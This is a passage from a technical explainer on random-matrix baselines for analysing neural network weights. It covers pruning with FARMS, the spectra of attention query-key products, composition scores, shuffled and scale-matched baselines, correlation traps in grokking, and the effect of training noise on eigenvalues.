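Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. AlphaPruning uses the exponent α to set the share of weights to remove from each part of a language model, with a larger share removed where α is higher. Another method then picks the individual weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones, while Wanda and SparseGPT also use a sample of text. Hu and colleagues replaced the exponents in AlphaPruning with those from FARMS and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 80 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely options.

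| Model and pruning method | Weights removed | Perplexity with AlphaPruning | Perplexity with FARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, SparseGPT | 70% | 18.7 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, SparseGPT | 80% | 96.0 | 79.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, Wanda | 80% | 772 | 505 |
| LLaMA-13B, magnitude | 70% | 2,029 | 414 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, SparseGPT | 85% | 401 | 411 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, Wanda | 85% | 3,499 | 3,766 |

FARMS lowered perplexity in most tests but raised it in a few. The largest improvements came in models that pruning had severely damaged. At 70 percent sparsity with SparseGPT, the improvement for LLaMA-7B was smaller than the variation between text samples.

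Accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks improved less. For LLaMA-7B with 80 percent of its weights removed by SparseGPT, average accuracy rose from 36.6 to 37.5 percent. With Wanda at the same level, average accuracy was 35.8 percent with FARMS and 34.1 percent with AlphaPruning. Removing the same share of weights everywhere gave 35.7 percent, so FARMS mostly recovered accuracy that was lost by using AlphaPruning.

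In image classification, the gain from adding FARMS to TempBalance was small. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 79.31 to 79.53 percent for ResNet-18, from 80.00 to 80.20 for ResNet-34, from 75.19 to 75.36 for VGG-16 and from 74.19 to 74.28 for VGG-19. With three runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 0.4 points, none of these differences is convincing alone, although all four are improvements. TempBalance without FARMS had raised accuracy by about one point over standard training.

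The more telling comparison includes the awkwardly shaped layers that are usually excluded. When Hu and colleagues let TempBalance adjust every layer of VGG-19, accuracy fell from 74.19 to 73.22 percent, close to the 73.11 percent of standard training. With FARMS, accuracy was 74.28 percent with every layer included and 73.99 percent with the usual exclusions. These results would be expected if shape had been distorting the exponents of the excluded layers.

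They also fine-tuned two models that predict fluid flow. For the smaller model, trained on the full data set, the relative error was 1.017 percent with FARMS and 1.078 percent with a related learning-rate method.

### What the windows lose

A window sees only part of any pattern that spans the matrix. Take the spiked model from the previous section, and suppose the entries of u and v are spread evenly over the rows and columns. A window with n′ rows and m′ columns then contains a spike whose norm is smaller by a factor of √(n′m′/(nm)). The scale of the noise shrinks too, from s√n to s√n′. In units of the window's own noise, the strength of the spike becomes

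$$t' = t\sqrt{m'/m}$$

as long as the rows remain the longer side, or the window is square.

A square window has a detection threshold of 1. A spike with t = 1.2 produces an outlier in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, but its strength falls to 0.84 in a 2,000 by 2,000 window, so the outlier disappears. A spike needs a t above 1.43 in the full layer to produce an outlier in a window of that size, and above 2.9 for a 500 by 500 window. For the last layer of ResNet-18, the windows keep all 100 columns, so t stays the same, but the threshold rises from 0.66 for the full matrix to 1 for the square window.

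FARMS can miss learned spikes. Hu and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because a rank-one component covers the whole matrix and so appears in any window, but it can be too weak there to stand out. If the spike is below the threshold in every window, pooling more windows doesn't help, because the averaged histogram has no outlier either. A pattern confined to a few rows and columns stands out more clearly in a window that contains all of it than in the full matrix, but other windows miss it altogether.

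Spectral measurements also vary more in smaller windows. The relative variation in a random window of side 500 is about four times that in a full matrix of side 4,096 for the largest eigenvalue, and about eight times for averages over the spectrum. If the windows cover the whole matrix, pooling them recovers most of the precision of the averages, but a few small windows can leave much of the matrix unmeasured.

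The pruning experiments are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues tried 16 combinations of window size and number of windows on LLaMA-7B with 80 percent of its weights removed. With windows of side 500, perplexity ranged from 88.1 to 99.2, sometimes worse than the 96.0 that AlphaPruning reached alone. With windows of side 1,000 or more, it ranged from 79.4 to 89.6. The headline figure of 79.4 is the best of the 16, so a reasonable choice of window should lower perplexity by between 7 and 17 percent compared with AlphaPruning alone.

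Losing a single outlier hardly changes the estimate of α, because that estimate averages over half of the spectrum. A researcher who wants to find outliers, however, should use the full matrix.

### A useful predictor need not be a true power law

The main evidence that α measures quality comes from comparisons of finished models. *SETOL* cites a study of hundreds of published vision and language models in which α, or α multiplied by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, predicted trends in accuracy without any training or test data. It also reports that measures based on the shape of the spectrum outperformed all the others in the study, including some that used the data. This account comes from the developer of the measures, so confirmation by other groups would be stronger evidence.

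Hu and colleagues used α to change how networks train and got slightly better networks, which is a different kind of evidence. They also ran a small experiment with a known answer, in which a student network had to learn a single direction from a teacher. Across students of different widths, the correlation between α and the student's alignment with that direction was −0.89 with FARMS and −0.51 with the usual method. But changing the width affects both alignment and α, so the correlation doesn't show that α would rank equally wide students by how well they had learned.

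*SETOL* treats an exponent α below 2 as a sign of possible overfitting, so a lower α indicates better quality only down to some point, which must be found by experiment.

Whether the tails are power laws is a separate question. Martin and Mahoney compared power-law, exponential, stretched exponential and log-normal fits in a range of pretrained networks. In every case, either a power law or a power law with a cut-off fitted best. Thamm and colleagues found no stable exponent in most of their Hill plots, and their formal tests rejected a simple power law in most layers. These results conflict less than they seem, because the best of several curves can still fit badly, and both groups found layers where a cut-off improved the fit.

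*SETOL* responds to one report of failure by suggesting that the cutoff and the exponent were not fitted together. That could explain a poor fit at one badly chosen cutoff, but it is a weaker response to the Hill plots, which show the estimate at every cutoff.

The exponent could predict quality even if no layer had a power-law tail. The Hill estimator calculates it from the average distance of the upper eigenvalues above a cutoff, on a logarithmic scale, and training tends to increase the largest eigenvalues. Simpler measures that don't involve a power law can detect the same change. When Martin and Mahoney varied the batch size, the stable rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one) fell as the batches got smaller and accuracy rose.

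The rankings can therefore succeed even if the tail doesn't follow a power law. Failed power-law tests matter more for claims that require a power-law tail, such as the assignment of layers to classes of heavy-tailed random matrices or the special status of α = 2. If the estimate of α keeps changing with the cutoff, a layer has no single exponent to compare with 2.

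## Baselines for products of weight matrices

Every baseline so far describes a single weight matrix. Researchers who study attention in language models often analyse the product of two matrices instead. The product of two random matrices has a different spectrum from a single random matrix, so it needs its own baseline.

### Why researchers study products

To score a pair of words, an attention head multiplies the first word's vector x by its query matrix W_Q and the second word's vector y by its key matrix W_K, then takes the dot product of the results. If the vectors have d entries and the head works in h dimensions, both matrices are h by d, and the score is proportional to

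$$x^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, y.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrote attention in this form to show that the scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible h by h matrix, and W_K by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves every score unchanged. Testing the product therefore avoids one problem with testing W_Q alone, because differences in row scale that W_K cancels do not affect the product. A second product, of the head's output and value matrices, determines what information the head copies from the positions it attends to.

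These products can be huge but have low rank. Elhage and colleagues also multiply in the matrices that convert words to vectors and back, giving a table of about 50,000 by 50,000 entries for each head. With h = 64, this table has at most 64 nonzero singular values, because the head reduces each input vector to 64 numbers.

Llama, Mistral and Pythia models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on word position, which puts a rotation matrix between W_Qᵀ and W_K. Rotating a Gaussian matrix doesn't change its distribution, so the random baseline is the same at every distance between words. But the trained spectrum can change with distance, and W_QᵀW_K without the rotation describes only a distance of zero.

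### Gaussian entries without a Gaussian spectrum

The individual entries of a random W_QᵀW_K look Gaussian because each is a sum of h products of two independent weights. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* showed this Gaussian shape in simulations.

The entries are also uncorrelated, but they are far from independent. Take d = 2 and h = 1, with query weights (2, 3) and key weights (1, 3). The product is

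$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 6 \\ 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first three entries determine the last one, because 6 × 3/2 = 9. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768 and h = 64, the product has 589,824 entries, but 94,208 numbers are enough to specify it.

The spectrum can show this dependence, but a histogram of the entries can't. A 768 by 768 Gaussian matrix has a participation ratio of about 384, whereas the ratio for a GPT-2 head's product can't exceed 64. Compared with the full Gaussian matrix, every head's spectrum would look highly concentrated, even before training. Angerami concludes in a companion post that a comparison with a Gaussian needn't account for the product's low rank, which is correct for the histogram of entries but not for the spectrum. Angerami's spectral analysis uses simulated products as its baseline.

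### The participation ratio of a random head

For the baseline, let Q and K be h by d matrices with independent standard Gaussian entries. The nonzero squared singular values of QᵀK are the eigenvalues of AB, where A = QQᵀ and B = KKᵀ. A and B are only h by h, so simulation is quick.

The sum of the eigenvalues of AB averages hd². For the sum of their squares, averaging over K first gives

$$(d^2 + d)\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2) + d\,(\mathrm{tr}\,A)^2,$$

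where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. When d is large, tr(A²) is about d²h(1 + h/d) and (tr A)² is about d²h², so the total is about d⁴h(1 + 2h/d). Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives the participation ratio. As a share of the h available dimensions, it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2h/d}.$$

For a single factor, the corresponding share is 1/(1 + h/d). Each random factor adds h/d to the relative variance of the eigenvalues, so two factors produce about twice the relative variance of one.

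| Model | d | h | One factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 64 | 0.923 | 0.857 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 64 | 0.962 | 0.926 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 64 | 0.889 | 0.800 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 256 | 0.889 | 0.800 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 128 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128 | 0.970 | 0.941 |

In all these models, h is d divided by the number of heads per layer, so the baseline depends only on that number. Pythia-1B and Pythia-70M have very different sizes but the same baseline, because both have eight heads per layer. A head with a share of 0.86 would look random in GPT-2 small, more evenly spread than random in Pythia-1B, and clearly concentrated in Llama 3.1 8B.

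The baseline varies little between random draws, so using the wrong one greatly distorts the comparison. In GPT-2 small, the share has a standard deviation of about 0.004 for a random product and about 0.002 for a single factor. A researcher who tested a random product against the single-factor value would find it about 30 standard deviations too low.

The spectrum of a product is also wider. Relative to their mean, the squared singular values of a random 768 by 64 matrix run from 0.51 to 1.66, while those of a random GPT-2 product run from 0.38 to 2.04. A value of 1.9 would therefore be an outlier for a single factor but within the random range for a product.

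### What Angerami found in trained heads

In *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, Angerami simulated products of random matrices with GPT-2's dimensions and found a wider spectrum, with a heavier upper tail, than the single-matrix law predicts. The work is part of a personal, unfinished project that covers 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Mistral families.

Some trained heads stay close to this baseline. One head in layer 7 of GPT-2 has a compact bulk that only slightly exceeds the expected upper edge, whereas one in layer 1 has several values far above that edge. The largest values are mostly in the earliest layers. Heads within a layer also differ widely, so a layer average can hide the fact that some heads are close to the baseline and others are far from it.

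The numbers are hard to compare with the table above because Angerami is inconsistent about what λ means. Angerami defines λ as a squared singular value, but also writes that the squares of the λs add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is true of the singular values themselves. In the plots, the sum of the λs grows in proportion to the spread of the entries, which also fits singular values. If λ is a singular value, the random share for GPT-2 small is about 0.96, not 0.857.

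The ambiguity also affects the ratio of the largest λ to the smallest, which Angerami puts at about 4 for most GPT-2 heads. For a random product, this ratio is a little over 5 if λ is a squared singular value and about 2.3 if it is a singular value, so the typical trained head could be either more even than a random one or less even. Comparisons with Angerami's own simulations are safer, as long as the code treats trained and random matrices the same way.

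Angerami found lower participation ratios in larger models and interprets them as a sign that heads in those models are more specialised. The changing baseline can't explain the lower ratios, because it mostly rises with model size, from 0.80 for Pythia-70M to 0.95 for Pythia-12B. The raw values therefore understate how far the larger models have moved from random.

Weight decay is another possible cause. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) shows, for a theoretical model of one head, that decay on the separate weights acts as a penalty on the sum of the attention matrix's singular values. This penalty favours spectra concentrated in a few singular values. For example, two singular values of 5 add up to 10, while a single singular value of 7.07 has the same sum of squares but a smaller sum. Models trained with different amounts of decay could therefore have different participation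 ratios even if their heads were equally specialised.

In Llama and Mistral, several heads share each key matrix, and Angerami repeated the matrix for each head. This doesn't change the baseline for each product, but heads with the same keys aren't independent observations.

Singular values also leave out part of what a head does. Suppose a head's key matrix were an exact copy of a Gaussian query matrix, so that each word attended most to words with similar vectors. In GPT-2 small, the product's participation ratio would be 0.76 of h, moderately below the random value. The product's eigenvalues would show the difference more clearly. None would be negative, whereas a random product has, on average, as many eigenvalues with negative real parts as with positive ones.

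Elhage and colleagues use this sign difference to detect heads that copy words. They found mostly positive eigenvalues in the output-value products of 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model, and checked that randomly initialized weights did not favor positive eigenvalues. They consider mostly positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some words less likely to recur.

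### A product measured against a single-matrix edge

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, Jha and Reagen (2025) applied the Marchenko-Pastur edge directly to a query-key product. They trained versions of a small language model, LLaMA-130M, to compare standard attention with latent attention, which passes queries and keys through a shorter vector to save memory. All heads share one set of position information in the "decoupled" version of latent attention, but not in the "Pre-RoPE" version.

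For each layer, Jha and Reagen pooled all the heads, computed W_QW_Kᵀ, divided it by the number of inputs and counted the eigenvalues above the edge, or outliers. Standard attention had 60 to 65 outliers per layer, which accounted for nearly 70 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues, while decoupled attention had none. They concluded that outliers reduce a layer's capacity and that sharing position information prevents them.

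The edge they used applies to a random matrix multiplied by its own transpose. For the standard model's pooled matrices, which are 768 by 768, this edge is 4. The squared singular values of a product of two independent Gaussian matrices of that size, with entries of variance 1, reach 6.75 after the corresponding rescaling. About 6 percent of them, or 47, are above 4, and these make up about 31 percent of the total. An untrained layer could therefore produce most of the reported outliers, but not their reported 70 percent share of the total. The count also depends on the scale of the weights, because the normalisation divides by the number of inputs but not by the measured variance.

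The order of multiplication causes a separate problem. Attention scores depend on W_QᵀW_K, whereas W_QW_Kᵀ measures how much the query and key weights overlap in the input space. The two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues but different singular values, and Jha and Reagen computed singular values. Pooling the heads also means eleven-twelfths of the entries in W_QW_Kᵀ compare one head's queries with another head's keys, which never interact in the model.

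Some of Jha and Reagen's results for latent attention are inconsistent with the method they describe. With 32 inputs, W_QW_Kᵀ has at most 32 nonzero singular values, yet they report 60 to 65 outliers per layer for Pre-RoPE. For decoupled attention, they report no outliers but give the outliers' share of the total as just below 30 percent, when it should be zero.

The models' performance doesn't support a simple link between outliers and lost capacity either. Decoupled and standard attention differed greatly in outliers but had practically the same perplexity, 26.86 and 26.89. Pre-RoPE was slightly worse at 27.72. A version without position information had concentrated spectra and a much higher perplexity of 31.54, but removing position information would harm a language model whatever it did to the spectra.

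### Composition scores between heads

Products can also connect heads in different layers. An earlier head adds its output to the running sum that passes through the model, and a later head reads from that sum. Elhage and colleagues measure how well the two match with a composition score. If A is the earlier head's output-value product and B is the later head's query-key or output-value product, transposed where necessary, the score is

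$$\frac{\|BA\|}{\|B\|\,\|A\|},$$

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The score is high when the directions that A writes to most strongly are also the ones that B reads most strongly.

Randomly oriented heads don't score zero. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/d. The squared score is a weighted average of such squared dot products, with weights that come from the two heads' singular values. It therefore averages exactly 1/d whatever those singular values are, and the score is about

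$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

The score expected by chance is 0.036 for GPT-2 small and 0.016 for a model with d = 4,096, so a raw score of 0.036 is at chance in the first model and 2.3 times chance in the second. The highest possible score also varies, depending on how evenly the heads use their directions. It is only 1/√h, or 0.125 for h = 64, when two heads use the same h directions equally, and it approaches 1 when one shared direction dominates both.

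Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes by default, which removes the effect of width on the chance level but not differences in how much scores vary by chance. For two randomly oriented heads, the score varies by about 1 percent if both have participation ratios near 55, and by about 14 percent if both have participation ratios of 5. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. If all its heads had participation ratios of 5, the highest score among these pairs would be about 50 percent above the chance level even with no communication between heads.

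It is easy to make mistakes when multiplying long chains of matrices. Elhage and colleagues later found that their composition scores were wrong because their software had reordered the matrices to save time. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the norm used in the composition score. The corrected diagram of their two-layer model showed more composition than the original. It also showed that two induction heads, which continue repeated passages of text, relied on an earlier head that the original diagram had not connected to them.

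Raw scores have worked poorly in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examined pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with an arbitrary other head. The comparison is with other trained heads, not random matrices, so it tests whether the score can distinguish known partners from other heads.

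Splitting each head's product into its 64 rank-one components gave a clearer result. In one head that helps the model avoid repeating a name, a single component scored 5 standard deviations above the average component when paired with a later head that the first head influences. The largest of 64 normally distributed values is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Removing the best-scoring component from heads of this kind generally weakened their measured effect on the later head by 7 to 14 percent.

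*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) ignores the strengths of the directions and compares only the h-dimensional spaces that two heads write to and read from. Its measure, the projection kernel, adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces. It ranges from 0 for perpendicular spaces to h for identical ones. Unlike the composition score, it doesn't change when a researcher rescales a head's internal directions.

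The projection kernel also needs a random baseline, which Yamagiwa and colleagues build from random subspaces. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions have an average kernel of h²/d, or 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A value of 5 therefore doesn't mean that two heads share five directions. If two heads share exactly one direction and are otherwise random, the kernel rises to about 6.2, roughly 8 standard deviations above the baseline.

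Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the projection kernel connected heads with known roles in GPT-2 small more clearly than the composition score did. The two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure. Part of that drop comes from the selection, because a pair that is high on only one measure still qualifies. The better match with known roles is stronger evidence for the kernel than the drop is, although the kernel gives equal weight to all of a head's directions, including those the head barely uses.

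A comparison between heads in the same layer can have yet another baseline. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a cosine similarity for matrices to compare different heads' output-value products and the spaces they read from and write to, and compares the results with those for random matrices of the same size. Without weighting by data, two random products have an average cosine of zero, because their entries are equally likely to agree or disagree in sign. Two random h-dimensional spaces, represented by the matrices that project onto them, have an average cosine of h/d, or 0.083 in GPT-2 small. A similarity of 0.08 would be far above chance for two products but about average for two random spaces.

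## Choosing a baseline other than independent Gaussian entries

For attention heads, simulated products are a better baseline than a full Gaussian matrix because they have the same low rank as the trained products. In a single weight matrix, training can change the distribution of the entries, the scales of the rows and the directions the matrix stretches most, and comparison with a Gaussian baseline doesn't separate these changes. To test one of these properties, a researcher needs random matrices that match the trained matrix in the others.

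| Baseline | Keeps | Destroys | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian entries with matched variance | Shape and overall scale | All other structure | Does the matrix differ from plain noise? |
| The network's own initial weights | The exact starting draw | Every change made in training | What did this training run change? |
| Trained entries, shuffled | The histogram of the entries | Their arrangement, including row scales | Does the arrangement matter? |
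| Gaussian entries with trained row and column scales | The length of every row and column | Patterns that link rows or columns | Is there more than uneven scales? |
| Trained singular values, random singular vectors | The whole spectrum | The directions | Do the directions matter? |
| A network trained on shuffled labels | Inputs, design and training method | The link between inputs and labels | Does the structure depend on the real task? |
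| A second training run | Task, design and training method | The particular random start and data order | Does the structure recur? |

When a baseline keeps more of the trained matrix, a difference between the two has fewer possible explanations. But the baseline may then also keep some of what the network learned, and the comparison will miss it.

### One matrix, three baselines

Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of Gaussian noise with s = 1 and give it three kinds of structure:

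- Half of the rows have standard deviation 0.9 and the other half 1.1, as in the earlier example.
- Three entries, in different rows and columns, equal 128.
- Training has added a learned direction, a spike of strength t = 3 spread evenly over all rows and columns. It changes each entry by only about 0.05.

A single huge entry is a rank-one component because it connects one input to one output. An entry of 128 has strength 128/√4096 = 2, so each of the three huge entries produces an outlier near 2.5. The learned direction produces one near 3.3. The uneven rows widen the bulk slightly and raise R, the normalised second moment of the eigenvalues. The table gives the values expected for large matrices.

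| Matrix | R | Outliers, in units of s√n |
|---|---|---|
| Trained matrix | 2.07 | Three near 2.5, one near 3.3 |
| Gaussian, same variance | 2.00 | None |
| Shuffled entries | 2.01 | Three near 2.5 |
| Gaussian, same row and column scales | 2.06 | Six near 2.5 |

All four outliers depart from the Gaussian baseline, and R is about 140 standard deviations above it. We can't tell from this comparison whether an outlier comes from a learned direction or a stray large weight.

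Shuffling moves the large entries to new positions, but each still has strength 2, so every shuffled copy has three outliers near 2.5. The trained matrix's three outliers are therefore expected in a matrix with these entries. Shuffling scatters the learned direction, so no shuffled copy has an outlier near 3.3. It also mixes the rows, so the trained matrix still differs from its shuffled copies in R because of its uneven row scales.

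For the scale-matched baseline, the researcher draws a Gaussian matrix and rescales its rows and columns in turn until their lengths match the trained ones. Rescaling only once would count chance variation in the lengths twice, which would put even a pure Gaussian matrix about two standard deviations below the baseline's R. The matched baseline includes the uneven rows. It also includes the effects of the large entries, because each large entry makes one row and one column more than twice as long as the others. Each long row and each long column produces a separate outlier in the baseline, for a total of six. The learned direction lengthens each row by only about 0.1 percent, so its outlier still stands out against this baseline.

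The result would be different if the learned direction affected only one output unit. The whole spike would be in one row, making that row about three times as long as the others. The scale-matched baseline would reproduce the outlier near 3.3, and the researcher would dismiss a learned feature as an effect of uneven row lengths.

A baseline that keeps the trained singular values but uses random singular vectors would reproduce the first row of the table exactly, because R and the outliers depend only on the singular values. It is useful for questions about direction. Suppose the researcher suspects from the layer's inputs that v is the learned input direction. After the trained matrix is applied, the squared length of v is about 10 times the average for all directions. With random singular vectors, the ratio would be 1, give or take 0.02.

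### Outliers that survive shuffling

WeightWatcher, Charles Martin's open-source tool, includes a test that shuffles a layer's entries and computes the spectrum. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), the test then estimates the variance for which the Marchenko-Pastur law best fits the bulk, and counts the eigenvalues that lie beyond the fitted edge by more than the expected Tracy-Widom variation. Martin and his co-authors call these eigenvalues correlation traps, but correlations between entries can't produce them, because shuffling destroys those correlations.

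*SETOL* attributes traps to unusually large entries and suggests that training may create such entries when it fails to find usable correlations. The spiked model gives the size required. In an n by m matrix, a single entry produces an outlier if it exceeds

$$(nm)^{1/4}\,s,$$

which is 64 standard deviations for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A moderately heavy tail is not enough. If the entries followed a logistic distribution, which has a heavier tail than a Gaussian, the largest of the 17 million would typically be only about 10 standard deviations from zero.

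Adding the same number to every entry adds a rank-one component, which shuffling also leaves unchanged. The component stands out from the other singular values only if the mean entry is above s/(nm)^(1/4), which is 1.6 percent of the standard deviation s at the same size.

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, applied the test to a network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on only 1,000 images, with starting weights eight times the usual size. The network showed grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly long before it does well on new ones. Accuracy on new images peaked after about a million steps. They continued training to 10 million steps without weight decay, and this accuracy fell to about 50 percent while the network still classified every training image correctly. They call this decline anti-grokking.

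The first layer had no traps after 100,000 steps and an average of 7.5 after 10 million, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The second layer had one at the end. With weight decay, the first layer ended with 2 and the second with 1, and accuracy declined only slightly. For peak accuracy in the runs without weight decay, one table in the paper lists one trap per layer, but the text and a separate statistical test give none. The later paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, also gives none.

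Prakash and Martin explain the traps by a large shift in the mean of the entries. In the first layer, which is 784 by 200, a mean of 5 percent of a standard deviation would be enough to produce an outlier. But a shifted mean adds only one component, so it can produce only one outlier after shuffling. Seven or more traps also require very large entries, at least 20 standard deviations each. In their goodness-of-fit test at the end of one run, the shuffled spectrum differed from the fitted law by 0.30 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov scale, where 0 is perfect agreement. Nine traps among 200 eigenvalues could account for only about 0.05 of this, so the bulk of the spectrum also fit poorly.

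The later paper found the same pattern in two other small models. One was a transformer trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after division. Its weight matrices had no traps before or during grokking. They had 4.9 on average in the last phase, when mean accuracy on new sums had fallen from 97 to 68 percent. The other model, a version of GPT-2 trained to combine pairs of facts, also developed traps as its accuracy declined.

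Traps appeared at about the same time as overfitting in all three models, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Very long training without weight decay gives a few weights time to grow very large and the network time to overfit. The paper reports that trap counts stayed near zero before anti-grokking even when the overall scale of the weights changed. This is expected, since the fitted edge scales with the weights, and it doesn't rule out that a few individual weights grew.

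Prakash and Martin also tried to separate harmful traps from benign ones. They replaced each trap with a random vector, fed random inputs to the original and altered networks, and compared the outputs. A large change in the outputs generally went with a large change in accuracy. But they call a trap harmful if replacing it changes accuracy in either direction, and replacing most traps either lowered accuracy further or had little effect. If replacing a trap lowers accuracy, the network was relying on it, so "harmful" is a misleading label.

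They also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but rightly treat this only as screening evidence. The counts suggest that these models contain some very large weights or shifted means, but without earlier versions of the models, we can't check whether accuracy on new text fell as the traps appeared.

### The weights of language models

Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) reports that histograms of GPT-2's weights look nearly Gaussian. But the singular values, plotted in order of size on logarithmic axes, roughly follow a power law with a sharp drop at the end, not the Marchenko-Pastur law. Conjecture concluded that the weights were less Gaussian than they looked. However, a Gaussian histogram doesn't guarantee a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum. For example, a large random orthogonal matrix has nearly Gaussian entries,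 but its singular values all equal 1.

The histograms were not quite Gaussian either. After a reader pointed out that they were too sharply peaked, Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) followed the weights of Pythia models, which come with 142 saved checkpoints from training. The query, key and value weights of the attention layers started out Gaussian and changed to a roughly logistic distribution after about 20,000 of 140,000 steps. The feed-forward weights changed within the first few thousand steps. The attention output weights stayed close to Gaussian throughout, in both histogram and spectrum.

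A histogram of weights can look logistic because the entries are independent draws from a logistic distribution, or because each row is exactly Gaussian with its own scale and the rows with larger scales supply the tails. A logistic distribution has an average fourth power of 4.2 times the squared variance, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Gaussian rows can produce the same ratio if their variances have a standard deviation of 63 percent of the average. A large square matrix with such rows would have R = 2.4, compared with 2.0 for one with independent logistic entries. Shuffling the entries of either matrix would give R = 2.0, so only the matrix with Gaussian rows would differ from its shuffled copy.

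In a follow-up post, Conjecture fitted a Gaussian and a logistic distribution to the entries of trained Pythia matrices, drew a random matrix of the same shape from each distribution, and compared the singular values. Most of the trained matrices had more singular values near zero than the Gaussian simulation and a much longer upper tail than either simulation. By universality, the logistic simulation was unlikely to fit much better than the Gaussian one. The mismatch therefore suggests that the difference comes from how the entries are arranged, including uneven row scales.

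A different simulation matched better. Because the blocks of a language model all add to one running sum, a signal can pass through any combination of them. For a model with only two blocks, each of which multiplies by a random matrix X₁ or X₂, the overall effect is

$$(I + X_2)(I + X_1) = I + X_1 + X_2 + X_2X_1,$$

where I leaves the signal unchanged. Deeper models include longer products, which widen the spectrum. Conjecture simulated this with 1,024 by 1,024 Gaussian matrices and found that the results looked most like the trained weights at depths of 10 to 20. The model they were comparing, with 800 million parameters, has 16 blocks. They suggest that a network's design may do more than its training data to determine the distribution of its weights.

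The match is weak evidence for that idea because Conjecture judged it by eye and tried several depths. The simulated matrix also describes the combined effect of many layers, whereas the trained matrices belong to single layers, and the post doesn't explain why training should make one resemble the other. Conjecture also tested whether later layers were closer to Gaussian, as they expected if the idea were right. This was roughly true of the matrices that write to the running sum, but those that read from it stayed about the same or developed heavier tails.

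### How training noise reshapes a spectrum

The noise in training updates can change a spectrum by itself. Suppose a symmetric matrix has its eigenvalues, 1.0 and 1.1, on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If noise changes both zeros to 0.1, the eigenvalues become about 0.94 and 1.16, and the gap between them more than doubles. Changing both zeros to −0.1 gives the same eigenvalues, so the gap widens even if the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative.

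Physicists call the motion of eigenvalues under repeated random changes to a symmetric matrix Dyson Brownian motion. Aarts and colleagues applied it to the eigenvalues xᵢ of WᵀW during training. With learning rate α and batch size B, one update changes an eigenvalue by

$$\Delta x_i = \alpha K_i + \frac{\alpha^2}{B}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{g_i^2}{x_i-x_j} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{B}}\sqrt{2}\,g_i\,\eta_i.$$

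The first term is the systematic change due to the training objective. The middle term pushes eigenvalues apart, most strongly when they are close together. The last term is a random step, where gᵢ sets the noise strength and ηᵢ is a standard normal variable.

If training continues until these effects balance, the distribution of the eigenvalues depends on α and B only through the ratio α/B. The spread of an eigenvalue around its target, and the gap between two eigenvalues with the same target, are both proportional to √(α/B). Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the gap. Aarts and colleagues confirmed this in small generative networks with 10 by 10 weight matrices, using learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 and batches of 4 to 64 examples. They also tested a 2 by 2 student that copies a teacher with two equal eigenvalues, for which the theory predicts an average gap of

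$$\sqrt{\pi\,\alpha A/B},$$

where A measures the strength of the noise. The fitted coefficient was 1.87, close to the predicted √π, or 1.77. They had to add the noise by hand in this model, because the natural noise fades as the student approaches the teacher.

How much noise changes the singular values of a matrix with larger weights depends on the starting weights. If those are independent Gaussian entries with equal variance, adding independent Gaussian noise of equal variance only rescales the distribution of singular values. The singular values of a random orthogonal matrix all equal 1, and the same kind of noise spreads them out. Noise with a tenth of the weights' standard deviation spreads them over a range from about 0.86 to 1.14. Comparing the trained weights with the initial weights would not show whether noise or learning caused this spread.

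Aarts and colleagues' result suggests that a researcher can check for such effects by retraining the network with a different α/B and seeing which features of the spectrum move. Features that scale with √(α/B) probably come from noise. So far the evidence comes only from very small models and plain gradient descent. Aarts and colleagues note that optimizers with adaptive learning rates, such as Adam, may behave differently.

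### Baselines that require other weights

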